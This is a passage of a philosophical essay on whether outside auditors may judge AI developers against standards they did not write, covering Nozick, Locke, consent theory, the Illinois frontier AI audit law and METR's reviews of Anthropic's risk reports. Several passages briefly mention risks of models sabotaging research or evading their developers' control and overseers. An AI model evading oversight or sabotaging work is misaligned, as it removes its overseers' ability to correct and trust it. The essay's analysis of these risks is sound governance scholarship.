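The association gets no rights that its members lacked, which limits it in developers' favour. People have to tolerate procedures roughly as good as their own and may forbid only those that are far riskier, so an auditor couldn't fail Larkfield just for using a slightly different test. The association also may not insist on approving every procedure in advance. If individuals had that right, Nozick observes, a criminal could refuse to approve any system of justice and then punish whoever tried to punish him.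 So this argument can support stopping a dangerous release, but it hardly supports requiring every developer to get a licence first.

It doesn't straightforwardly give an auditor access to Larkfield's files either. Nozick thinks nobody may force an accused person to take part in proceedings before establishing their guilt. But he also thinks people are entitled to information showing that a procedure about to affect them is reliable and fair, and may resist if they don't get it. Larkfield could therefore keep its test logs private, but its neighbours could treat its tests as unproven.

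Restricting a risky activity also raises the question of who pays. Nozick gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who might never hurt anyone. A driving ban would seriously disadvantage this driver, and the people it makes safer may owe the driver compensation. But residents owe nothing to a factory owner whom they stop from using an efficient but very risky process. Larkfield seems more like the factory owner, at least when it wants to release a model that could do great damage.

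Varden objects that the dominant firm in Nozick's argument is not neutral, because it acts for its clients. If an independent accuses one of those clients, the firm chooses the procedure for proving the accusation and then judges whether the independent has proved it. Nozick's compensation, on one reading, consists of letting the independent use the firm's procedures, which is what the firm wanted anyway. In Varden's view, this replaces right with might. She suggests that Nozick's followers should give up the idea that individuals have a natural right to enforce their own rights, and hold instead that only a state can enforce rights without wronging anyone.

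This seems correct, and it brings the argument back to the maxim about judging one's own case. An auditor that the neighbours set up and control is on one side of the dispute. Nozick may have shown that the neighbours can defend themselves against Larkfield, but that doesn't make their judgement impartial. A public authority that answers to both the neighbours and Larkfield's owners has a better claim to be impartial, though it looks much more like Kant's state than Nozick's firm.

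### Judges without a common lawmaker: sovereign states

Locke noticed that independent governments are in a state of nature, because no government has authority over them. Yet they accept outside judgement, and two of the arrangements they use show how judging can be separate from making rules.

One example is peer review at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. In its reviews of foreign aid, officials from two donor countries join OECD staff in examining how a third runs its aid programme. The criteria come largely from recommendations that the member countries adopted together. A bad report leads to published recommendations and difficult questions at the next review, but no fine.

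The OECD also reviews how countries enforce its 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials. The criteria come from the convention itself, and the country under review can comment on the report but can't block it. In 2008 the reviewers sharply criticised Britain's outdated bribery laws, after British prosecutors had dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010. The report was only one of several pressures for reform, but it evidently had some influence even though it carried no penalty. South Africa, which isn't an OECD member, had no part in drafting the convention but joined ten years later and accepted review against it.

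The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, issues binding judgments. It hears a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, either for that dispute, in a treaty, or through a standing declaration about future cases. The court applies law it didn't write: treaties, general principles of law and customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as obligatory. No state wrote the customary rules alone, and many states are newer than the rules.

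If a state ignores a judgment, the winner can appeal to the UN Security Council, but the power to enforce, the third thing Locke found missing, can still be lacking. Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 for supporting armed rebels and mining its harbours. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost that argument and withdrew from the case. In 1986 the court ruled against it, relying largely on customary law. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

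Both arrangements show that a party can accept a judge without giving that judge any power to legislate, but they don't show that a party must accept one. In 2006 the court declined to hear the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Rwanda because Rwanda had not accepted its jurisdiction. The accusations included breaches of the ban on genocide, which binds every state whether or not it agrees. So in international law a state can be bound by a rule it never accepted and still refuse the judge. A developer might well ask for the same privilege of refusing an auditor.

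### Does judging stay separate from lawmaking?

The most familiar doubt about separating judging from lawmaking is that a judge who applies a vague standard partly makes the rule. An auditor does this when deciding whether a two-hour check counts as "adequate" testing. Hobbes would have agreed, since he says that people who disagree about good and evil can set up an arbitrator and make "his sentence the rule thereof", and he describes an arbitrator's justice as the act of defining what is just.

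The best reply is that a judge fills gaps in a standard that somebody else chose, and has to justify each addition by that standard's wording and purpose. An auditor can decide how long an adequate test lasts, but not that Larkfield should also pay its staff more. Whoever wrote the standard can also overrule the auditor by rewriting it. The auditor has even less discretion if it must publish its interpretations, apply them to every developer alike, and use new ones only for later conduct. Larkfield also has less reason to complain if it chose the vague word itself, just as courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it.

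This reply works well for a word like "adequate" in an otherwise detailed standard, but badly when the whole standard is a phrase such as "acceptable risk", because the auditor then supplies nearly everything that decides the result. Such an auditor needs the same kind of authority as a lawmaker.

A second objection is that a judge who may use no outside rule can't condemn a low standard. METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's published claims, for example. Such reviews can show that a claim is wrong or badly supported, but there is little to check when a company claims very little.

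Locke and Nozick have an answer here, since both believe in a duty not to endanger people that no company or legislature wrote. A judge can measure a developer's promise against that duty and find the promise far too weak. The duty is enough to decide a flagrant case. If Larkfield released a model that it knew would give anyone a working recipe for a deadly virus, a judge would not need a statute to call that wrong.

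Most cases are less clear, and Nozick admits that the natural duty settles little. He considers the idea that an act violates someone's rights when its expected harm to that person (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) reaches a fixed threshold. But the tradition he works in holds that stealing even a penny violates a person's rights, which would put the threshold at one penny. A one-in-a-million chance of costing someone $10,000 would then reach it, and hardly anyone could drive to work without violating someone's rights. He finds no principled place to set the threshold higher, and concedes that nobody has produced a satisfactory alternative.

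Risks that are tolerable individually can also add up to one that isn't. If ten developers each imposed such a risk, a judge who examined them one at a time would pass all ten. Someone has to decide which of them may go ahead, perhaps by asking whose models are valuable enough to justify the danger, and Nozick concedes that a state of nature contains no body entitled to make that decision. An impartial judge can therefore enforce the minimum that nearly everyone accepts, but the hardest disputes over AI are about how much risk is acceptable above that minimum. To settle those, the judge needs a threshold from someone with the authority to set it.

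The last doubt concerns the comparison with states. Countries may choose their judges because no government stands above them and because each claims to act for a people. Neither reason applies to Larkfield, which exists as a company under the law of a state that already has a legislature and courts. Hobbes thought that someone could act in the name of even a hospital or a bridge only where a civil government already existed. So Larkfield has no good claim to the privilege that Rwanda enjoyed. The objection also makes it hard to see why anyone should bother to justify a judge who doesn't make law, if the company is already subject to a legitimate lawmaker.

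The company's owners and staff have all the rights Locke gave to people, but those rights never included being the final judge of the risks they impose on others, and forming a company doesn't change that. Separating the judge from the lawmaker is still useful, though, where the lawmaker's reach ends. Larkfield's own legislature may have written nothing about a new kind of danger, or the chemical plant may be in another country, whose voters have no say in Larkfield's laws and whose officials can't enter its offices. Larkfield and those neighbours are in something like Locke's state of nature. An impartial judge who holds Larkfield to the duty not to endanger them would leave both sides better off, even before their governments agree on a rule.

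## Audits against a developer's own published commitments

An impartial judge needs a standard to apply, and the developer can supply one. Larkfield, for example, has promised to test each model before its own staff start using it, and an outsider can check whether it did. Premise 2 of the authorship objection, that the developer neither wrote nor accepted the standard, is false here because Larkfield made the promise itself. The objection therefore fails even if premise 1 is true.

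### Why a published commitment binds

Even philosophers who doubt that anyone owes obedience to a state, such as Simmons, tend to accept that people can bind themselves by voluntary acts, and promising is a clear example. A promise gives its recipient a claim that the promiser can't cancel alone. If Larkfield promised a customer that it would test each model, it needs the customer's permission to stop, even if testing has become expensive.

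A safety policy on a company's website is a less clear case, because it has no named recipient and may say only what the company "intends" to do. Someone who mentions that she plans to drive into town on Friday hasn't promised anyone a lift. But if she knows that her neighbour has cancelled a taxi because of it, she owes the neighbour at least a phone call if her plans change. Similarly, because of Larkfield's testing policy, a hospital group may choose its model over a rival's, and campaigners may stop pressing for a testing law. If Larkfield then drops the tests without telling them, it lets down people it encouraged to rely on those tests, even if the policy stated only an intention.

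This reason applies more strongly to customers than to the people at risk. A family living next to a chemical plant that runs Larkfield's model may never have heard of the policy. The family can hardly complain that Larkfield disappointed their expectations, though they can complain that it endangered them.

Companies also owe their customers and investors honesty, even when they have promised nothing. If Larkfield says "we test every model" but tests only half of them, it deceives customers who think they are buying a safer product and investors who think an accident is unlikely. However, Larkfield could satisfy this duty by announcing that it has stopped testing, whereas a promise to test would oblige it to run the tests.

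None of this clearly obliges Larkfield to open its files. A company that asks the public to trust its word looks bad if it refuses every check, but refusing doesn't break its promise. So an audit against a developer's own standard still requires either the developer's agreement, which Anthropic has given, or a law like the one Illinois has passed.

### What the Illinois Act requires

The Illinois Senate passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, by 52 to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. Most of the Act follows the definitions and structure of earlier laws in California and New York. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis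 Wright Tremaine, identifies the compulsory audit as the most notable addition.

The audit duty applies to any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that reached the same capabilities below the computing threshold would be exempt, even if its model was dangerous.

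From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework for catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

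The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. Four concern the main decisions about a model: which outside standards and best practices the developer uses, at what thresholds a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards the developer then applies, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The other six are outside assessors, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased models, safety incidents, internal governance, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades its overseers.

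Section 10(d) of the Act requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers more than the developer's own framework but less than the whole Act. Section 10 obliges the developer to follow its framework, so the auditor must check that it does. The auditor must also check compliance with duties that the legislators wrote into the section themselves, such as publishing a transparency report with each new model and making no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover other parts of the Act, such as Section 15, which gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. Summaries of the Act describe the audit's scope differently. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, describes an audit of compliance with the framework, while Levi and colleagues describe an audit of the developer's compliance more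 generally, and Latham & Watkins call it an "annual compliance audit".

The developer hires and pays the auditor, but can't tie the fee to the result. It must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read these materials on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

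Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why. If the officials ask for the report, the developer may still give them a redacted version.

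The legislators therefore wrote the headings of the standard and most of the procedure. They left developers to fill in the parts that determine how strict it is:

| Subject | Fixed by the Act | Left to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | A definition of catastrophic risk and a duty to set thresholds | Where the thresholds lie and how to test for them |
| Safeguards | A duty to describe how it applies them | Which ones to use and how strong to make them |
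| Outside assessors, besides the annual auditor | A duty to describe its approach to using them | Whom to use, how often and with what access |
| Changes to the framework | A yearly review, and publication of material changes with a justification within 30 days | What to change and why |

Section 10 does not require the auditor to judge whether the thresholds are low enough. A framework that permitted the release of almost any model could pass the audit if it covered the ten topics and the developer followed it.

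Larkfield's duty to have a framework isn't voluntary and rests on the legislature's authority. But Larkfield chose what to put under each heading, so it can't disown a threshold merely because the law required it to set one.

The Illinois General Assembly made a developer liable for penalties if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", as well as if it breaks the legislators' rules. The amount depends on how severe the violation is. A bad audit report doesn't trigger a penalty automatically, because the Attorney General has to bring a civil action. Nobody else can sue under the Act, so a hospital that relied on a framework, or a family endangered by a breach of one, has to hope that the Attorney General acts.

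The state agency may also let developers comply with an equivalent federal law on incident reporting and audits instead of the state law. The FRONTIER Act, which would likewise have auditors check developers against their own frameworks, might one day qualify.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, but Anthropic has already accepted outside review. The evaluator METR has examined several of Anthropic's risk reports, which explain how dangerous the company believes its models are and why. In most of these reviews, METR checks whether the evidence supports a claim. One review also depended on a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

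In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and broadly agreed with the company. Its May review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) accepted this conclusion but not the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

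METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden this distinction, which matters because a company that reaches a correct conclusion by a poor argument may be wrong about its next model.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August risk report that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But it disagreed about Anthropic's own early warning threshold, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

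Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

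METR made this criticism by applying a threshold Anthropic had written to Anthropic's own figures and reaching a different conclusion from the company's. Readers of the public report could hardly have done the same, because Anthropic had stated its doubts only in the private report.

METR had unusually good access for this work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They saw test scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

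METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

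Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious if faster AI development is dangerous, though the redactions also protect the company's lead. Readers have to trust METR's judgement to a degree that METR considers far from ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

The terms of these reviews have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. METR (2026) was allowed to test Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

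### What Anthropic has committed itself to

Anthropic's current commitment to outside review dates from September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of embedded outside evaluators. Their job includes verifying that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

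In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun this work and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluating the company. Anthropic wrote that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It therefore wants evaluators to see that information and share reasoned conclusions.

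Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, desks and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact some sensitive findings. This arrangement improves on the terms Jurkovic and colleagues worked under.

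The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request an external review of a risk report. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and should do so next time.

The arrangement depends on Anthropic's continued agreement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. That seems too strong, since METR's criticisms were specific and Anthropic let it publish them. But a much worse finding would give Anthropic a much stronger reason to end the arrangement, and the embedded team has not yet had to deliver one.

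### Promising little, and promising less later

Besides making few promises, a developer can make vague ones. An auditor can show that Larkfield skipped a test it had named, but would struggle to show that Larkfield broke a promise to take "appropriate precautions".

However, an honest developer may make vague commitments because nobody yet knows what a precise promise should say. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) observes that companies don't generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and she worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it.

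A developer can also make a precise promise and withdraw it before breaking it. Suppose Larkfield realises in October that it can't finish testing its new model before its engineers need it in November. If they use the model anyway, Larkfield breaks its framework. If Larkfield deletes the promise first, it has followed its framework all year, and an auditor in December finds no deviation. Under the Illinois Act, Larkfield has 30 days to publish the new version and its justification for the change, so the engineers might already be using the model when the public finds out. Deleting the promise after the engineers had started would presumably not help, because Larkfield had to comply with the framework in force then.

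Forbidding developers from revising their commitments would be a poor solution, because a test that was informative last year may be useless for this year's models. Developers would also make fewer commitments if they could never drop one.

### A strict developer and a lax one

A developer audited against its own promises has an incentive to promise less. Suppose the same auditor examines Larkfield and an invented rival, Dunmore. Larkfield makes ten specific safety promises, including a full set of tests before any internal use. Dunmore makes two: to run the tests it considers appropriate before release, and to write down the results. Suppose also that the companies are equally careful, and each promise has an independent 5% chance of being broken in a given year. Larkfield's chance of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Dunmore's is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

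This year Larkfield runs 19 of the 20 tests it committed to on time and the last one a week late, after its engineers have started using the model. Dunmore runs five tests and writes them up. The auditor correctly reports a deviation at Larkfield and none at Dunmore. Customers who read only the summaries may conclude that Dunmore is safer, although it ran a quarter as many tests. Larkfield's lawyers will probably recommend a shorter framework next year. Its engineers may go on running 20 tests for a while, but outsiders could no longer hold the company to that number.

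The Act softens this problem a little. An auditor reports on substantial compliance and material deviations, so one late test might not count, and a court can set a low penalty for a minor breach. The maximum fine for a first violation is also small, at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Lost customers and bad press would probably worry Larkfield more than a fine, and they don't depend on what the Act counts as material.

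The duty to publish reasons for changes also helps, because Larkfield has to defend a shorter framework in public. If it says it removed a test because a better one replaced it, experts can check whether that is true, and admitting that it dropped a commitment because competitors don't make it would be embarrassing. But the Act doesn't require the reason to be good, so a developer that doesn't mind embarrassment can comply by publishing a weak one, as long as it isn't misleading.

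Comparing companies' frameworks addresses the misleading summaries more directly. Since every large developer must publish a framework on the same ten topics, a journalist or insurer can see that Larkfield promises 20 tests while Dunmore promises whatever testing it considers appropriate. Dunmore must also explain how it incorporates industry best practices, which gets harder to do convincingly as its rivals' practices improve. Published audit reports would be much more useful if they described how demanding each framework was as well as whether the company followed it. Comparisons work best for promises with numbers or dates, and less well for different methods of estimating the same risk.

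A legislature could also set minimum content, not just topics, for example by requiring every large developer to run a specified set of tests before internal use. Dunmore would then have to run those tests too, and Larkfield would no longer be at a disadvantage for having promised them. But Dunmore could truthfully object that it neither wrote nor accepted that part of the standard. The authorship objection would then apply again to the clauses that did the most to stop developers from setting themselves easy standards.

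## Consent: what developers have agreed to, and whether they must agree

Dunmore would not have written a legislature's list of required tests, but it might still have accepted the list. A company can accept a rule by signing it or by doing something that others reasonably take as agreement. Some philosophers think it is enough that the company would have agreed if it were reasonable. Even if Dunmore has not agreed in any of these ways, it still has to show that its agreement is needed.

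### What a developer can agree to, and how

A developer can agree to be examined, to the standard, or to the consequences of the result, and agreeing to one doesn't imply agreeing to the others. If Larkfield gladly lets a laboratory test its newest model, but thinks the laboratory's pass mark is absurd and refuses to delay a release whatever the score, it has consented only to the examination.

Express consent is agreement that someone states, usually in writing. Tacit consent is agreement that someone shows by silence or conduct. If the chair of a meeting proposes moving the next session to Thursday, asks for objections and hears none, the people in the room have tacitly agreed. Hypothetical consent is agreement that a party would have given if asked, or if it had been reasonable and well informed.

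Express consent binds only if the party knows what it is agreeing to, has a real alternative and can refuse. Larkfield's signature would mean little if the page with the pass marks were blank, if an official had threatened to close the company unless it signed, or if the auditor counted an unreturned form as a yes. Tacit consent also needs a shared understanding that the silence or conduct counts as agreement. Simmons adds, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), that objecting must not do the objector too much harm. Silence would not count as consent if the chair had threatened to sack anyone who spoke up, because people would be staying silent out of fear.

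Hypothetical consent involves no act of agreement, so it justifies much less than actual consent. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would presumably agree, but must stop if the patient wakes and says no, however sensible the operation. Larkfield, like the patient who has woken, can answer for itself. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was right to say, in the 1970s, that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. An argument that any reasonable developer would accept outside tests may show that the tests are a good idea, but it doesn't show that any developer has agreed to them.

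Asking what a developer would accept can still be informative. Larkfield may refuse to run a costly test because its rivals won't run it, yet prefer a rule requiring all of them to run it over having no rule. Its refusal is then poor evidence of what it thinks of the rule.

### The Seoul commitments

The widest express agreement by AI developers to a common standard is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Four more, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, joined later.

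The companies promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them. They would set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would keep risks below them. If they couldn't, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

They have kept these promises unevenly. In March 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories, so eight of the twenty, including IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu, had missed the deadline. xAI had published only a draft, which covered future models, and finished it that August.

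People can also disagree about whether a company has kept a promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a safety document for it about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about safety testing. Google, which had called the March release experimental, said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody was responsible for settling the dispute.

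The companies that signed in Seoul agreed to a standard, most of whose details they would fill in themselves, but they did not agree to let anyone audit them against it. They promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in checking whether they followed their frameworks, and they accepted no penalties. Premise 2 of the authorship objection (that the developer neither wrote nor accepted the standard) is therefore false for an audit that checks only whether a signatory has published its thresholds, though the signatory can still turn the auditor away. Signing also did not commit a company to standards written by anyone else, so Meta did not contradict itself when it signed in Seoul and refused to sign the European Union's Code of Practice the next year.

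### Does selling in a market count as accepting its rules?

Locke relied on tacit consent because hardly anyone has expressly agreed to be governed. He held that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws while they do so, even if they only stay for a week or travel on the highway. By this reasoning, a company that sells its model in Illinois has accepted the state's audit law.

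David Hume attacked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He asked whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on each day's wages is free to leave. Hume compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying on board when the only way off is to jump into the ocean.

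Large AI developers are much better placed than Hume's peasant. Their lawyers read new statutes closely, and they can leave one market while still selling in others. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the European Union because of uncertainty about the rules there, and it kept releasing models elsewhere. Illinois's audit duty starts almost eighteen months after the law was signed, which gives developers a fair amount of time to decide whether to stay.

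Leaving one's home country is harder. Larkfield would have to move its staff and data centres, and it might not be able to take its models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers American export control law to apply most clearly to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. A government that used the law this way could forbid Larkfield to take its weights, its most valuable possession, abroad. The company's position would then be closer to that of the man on the ship.

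Even if developers can leave the market freely, their conduct counts as tacit consent only if whoever set the terms was entitled to set them. Suppose a gang announces that anyone who opens a shop on Mill Street agrees to pay it a tenth of the takings. A baker who knows this and opens a shop there anyway hasn't agreed to pay, because the gang had no right to set terms for the street. Similarly, a campaign group can't obtain Larkfield's consent by declaring that every developer that releases a model accepts the group's scorecard. A legislature with the right to regulate the market can treat entry as acceptance, but it hardly needs to, since it already has the authority that consent was supposed to provide.

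Entering a market still weakens some complaints about its rules. A company that started selling in Illinois after the law passed can't say that the audit duty took it by surprise, though it can argue that the duty is a bad idea.

### Fair play

Larkfield may owe something because of what it has gained rather than what it has agreed to. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed the idea in 1964. He required that the scheme be just, that its benefits depend on nearly everyone cooperating, and that the person bound by it have accepted those benefits.

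Suppose Larkfield's four main rivals pay for strict outside audits. Hospitals come to trust AI models as a result, and Larkfield sells to those hospitals without an audit of its own. The rivals can complain that Larkfield benefits from a reputation they paid for.

Nozick used his story about the neighbours' public address system against this argument. He also argued, more bluntly, that nobody may give you a book you did not request and then take your money to pay for it.

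The objection works against benefits that people merely receive, but less well against benefits they seek out and use. Larkfield has only received a benefit if it finds hospitals friendlier than before. But if its sales staff tell those hospitals that independent auditors keep the industry safe, Larkfield has accepted the benefit and is using it to sell, so Nozick's example no longer fits.

Even then, Larkfield owes this obligation to the rivals that carried the burden, not to people who live near a chemical plant that runs its model. It could probably meet the obligation by buying a comparable audit. It would not have to accept the rivals' own standard if they had included a test that only their equipment can run, because Rawls's argument applies only to just schemes. Fair play therefore supports a duty to share the burden, but it gives the public at risk no claim of its own.

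### Whether a company has a person's claim to consent

So far Larkfield's consent has counted as if Larkfield were a person. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can indeed be an agent in its own right, with judgements that differ from its members'. Suppose three Larkfield directors agree that the company should release a model only if the tests were thorough and the safeguards are strong. They then vote:

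| Director | Were the tests thorough? | Are the safeguards strong? | Release the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers contradict the rule that all three directors accept, so the board needs a procedure for making its answers consistent. If it votes on the first two questions and draws the conclusion from those votes, Larkfield will release a model that two of its three directors would have held back. It makes sense to call that decision the company's, since most of the board would have decided otherwise.

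An organisation that can reach and act on decisions like this can also make promises and answer for breaking them. That is why the Seoul commitments bind Google and not just the executive who approved them. But List and Pettit think a group agent should have rights only so far as this serves the interests of individual human beings, so they don't conclude that companies have the same rights as people. On their view, Larkfield can consent, but other people need its consent only if requiring it is good for people.

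David Ciepley raises a different doubt in *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), arguing that corporations owe their special powers to public law. A corporation owns property in its own name, its shareholders' personal creditors can't seize that property, and its shareholders don't have to pay its debts. People could not create all of this by contract, because it also restricts outsiders who never signed.

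Shareholders' protection from their company's debts matters particularly when the company might cause a disaster. Suppose Larkfield is worth $20 billion and its model does $50 billion of damage. The shareholders lose at most $20 billion, and the victims or the taxpayers bear the other $30 billion. The public grants this protection, so it can reasonably ask to have the risk examined in return.

Ciepley's argument has limits as a case for audits. It gives the strongest claim to the state that chartered the company, which may not be the state that wants the audit. A state also can't attach any condition it likes to a charter. For example, it can't ban the company from criticising the governor. The argument hardly applies to a developer organised as an ordinary partnership, because the partners are personally liable for its debts.

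Developers can reply that the people behind every company do have claims to consent. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), when it protected a family-owned company's religious freedom to protect that of its owners. Larkfield's owners have property at stake, and its employees have private lives. An auditor who wants to read an engineer's personal messages needs more than Larkfield's permission.

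This reply justifies limits on how auditors work, but not a veto over the standard, because none of these people has a right to be the final judge of the risks they impose on others. A shareholder who dislikes the standard can also sell their shares, while someone who lives near the plant may find it much harder to move.

### The people nobody asked

The neighbours of the chemical plant haven't consented either, which gives them an argument of their own against a developer's veto:

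1. Larkfield's model exposes the neighbours to a serious risk that they never accepted.
2. If every outside standard needs Larkfield's consent, Larkfield can block any of them by refusing.
3. While it refuses, the model runs under Larkfield's own standard.
4. The neighbours have no similar power to block Larkfield's standard.
5. So requiring only the developer's consent settles the dispute in the developer's favour.

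Giving the neighbours a veto as well would not solve the problem. If 1,000 households live near the plant and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Almost no risky activity could go ahead. Requiring unanimous consent is therefore unworkable for both sides, and decisions need a procedure that does not depend on it.

Larkfield might answer that an audit rule forces the company to do something, while the neighbours only face a small chance of harm. This is a good answer when the chance is very small or the harm is minor. For example, nobody needs their neighbours' permission to drive past their houses. But exposing people to a serious risk of being killed itself needs a justification, so the answer is a poor one when the harm is mass death.

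The argument refutes Larkfield's claim to a veto, but it doesn't establish which standard should replace Larkfield's. A campaign group's standard can't be adopted by default, because the neighbours may never have asked the group to speak for them. Some philosophers say that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, but that principle needs its own defence.

Suppose instead that Larkfield builds a model that plans routes for expert mountaineers. The company tells them how often the model has been wrong, and they buy it anyway. If the risk falls only on these customers, the argument from third parties does not support an outside standard. An authority that banned the model for being wrong too often would be overruling the mountaineers as well as the company, so the authorship objection is strongest in this case.

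Even in this case, an auditor can protect the climbers' choice by checking the published error rate. Their consent depends on knowing that rate, and if Larkfield has understated it, they have agreed to a risk they don't understand. It would therefore make little sense to refuse the check because the climbers are willing.

Few frontier models resemble the mountaineering model. A general-purpose model that someone buys to write software may also help a criminal attack a hospital, and customers can't consent to that risk for patients who have never heard of the developer.

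### The US voluntary framework and the June 2026 export controls

In 2026 the American government created an examination of AI models that supposedly rests on developers' consent. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The order states that nothing in its provisions on this framework authorises mandatory licensing.

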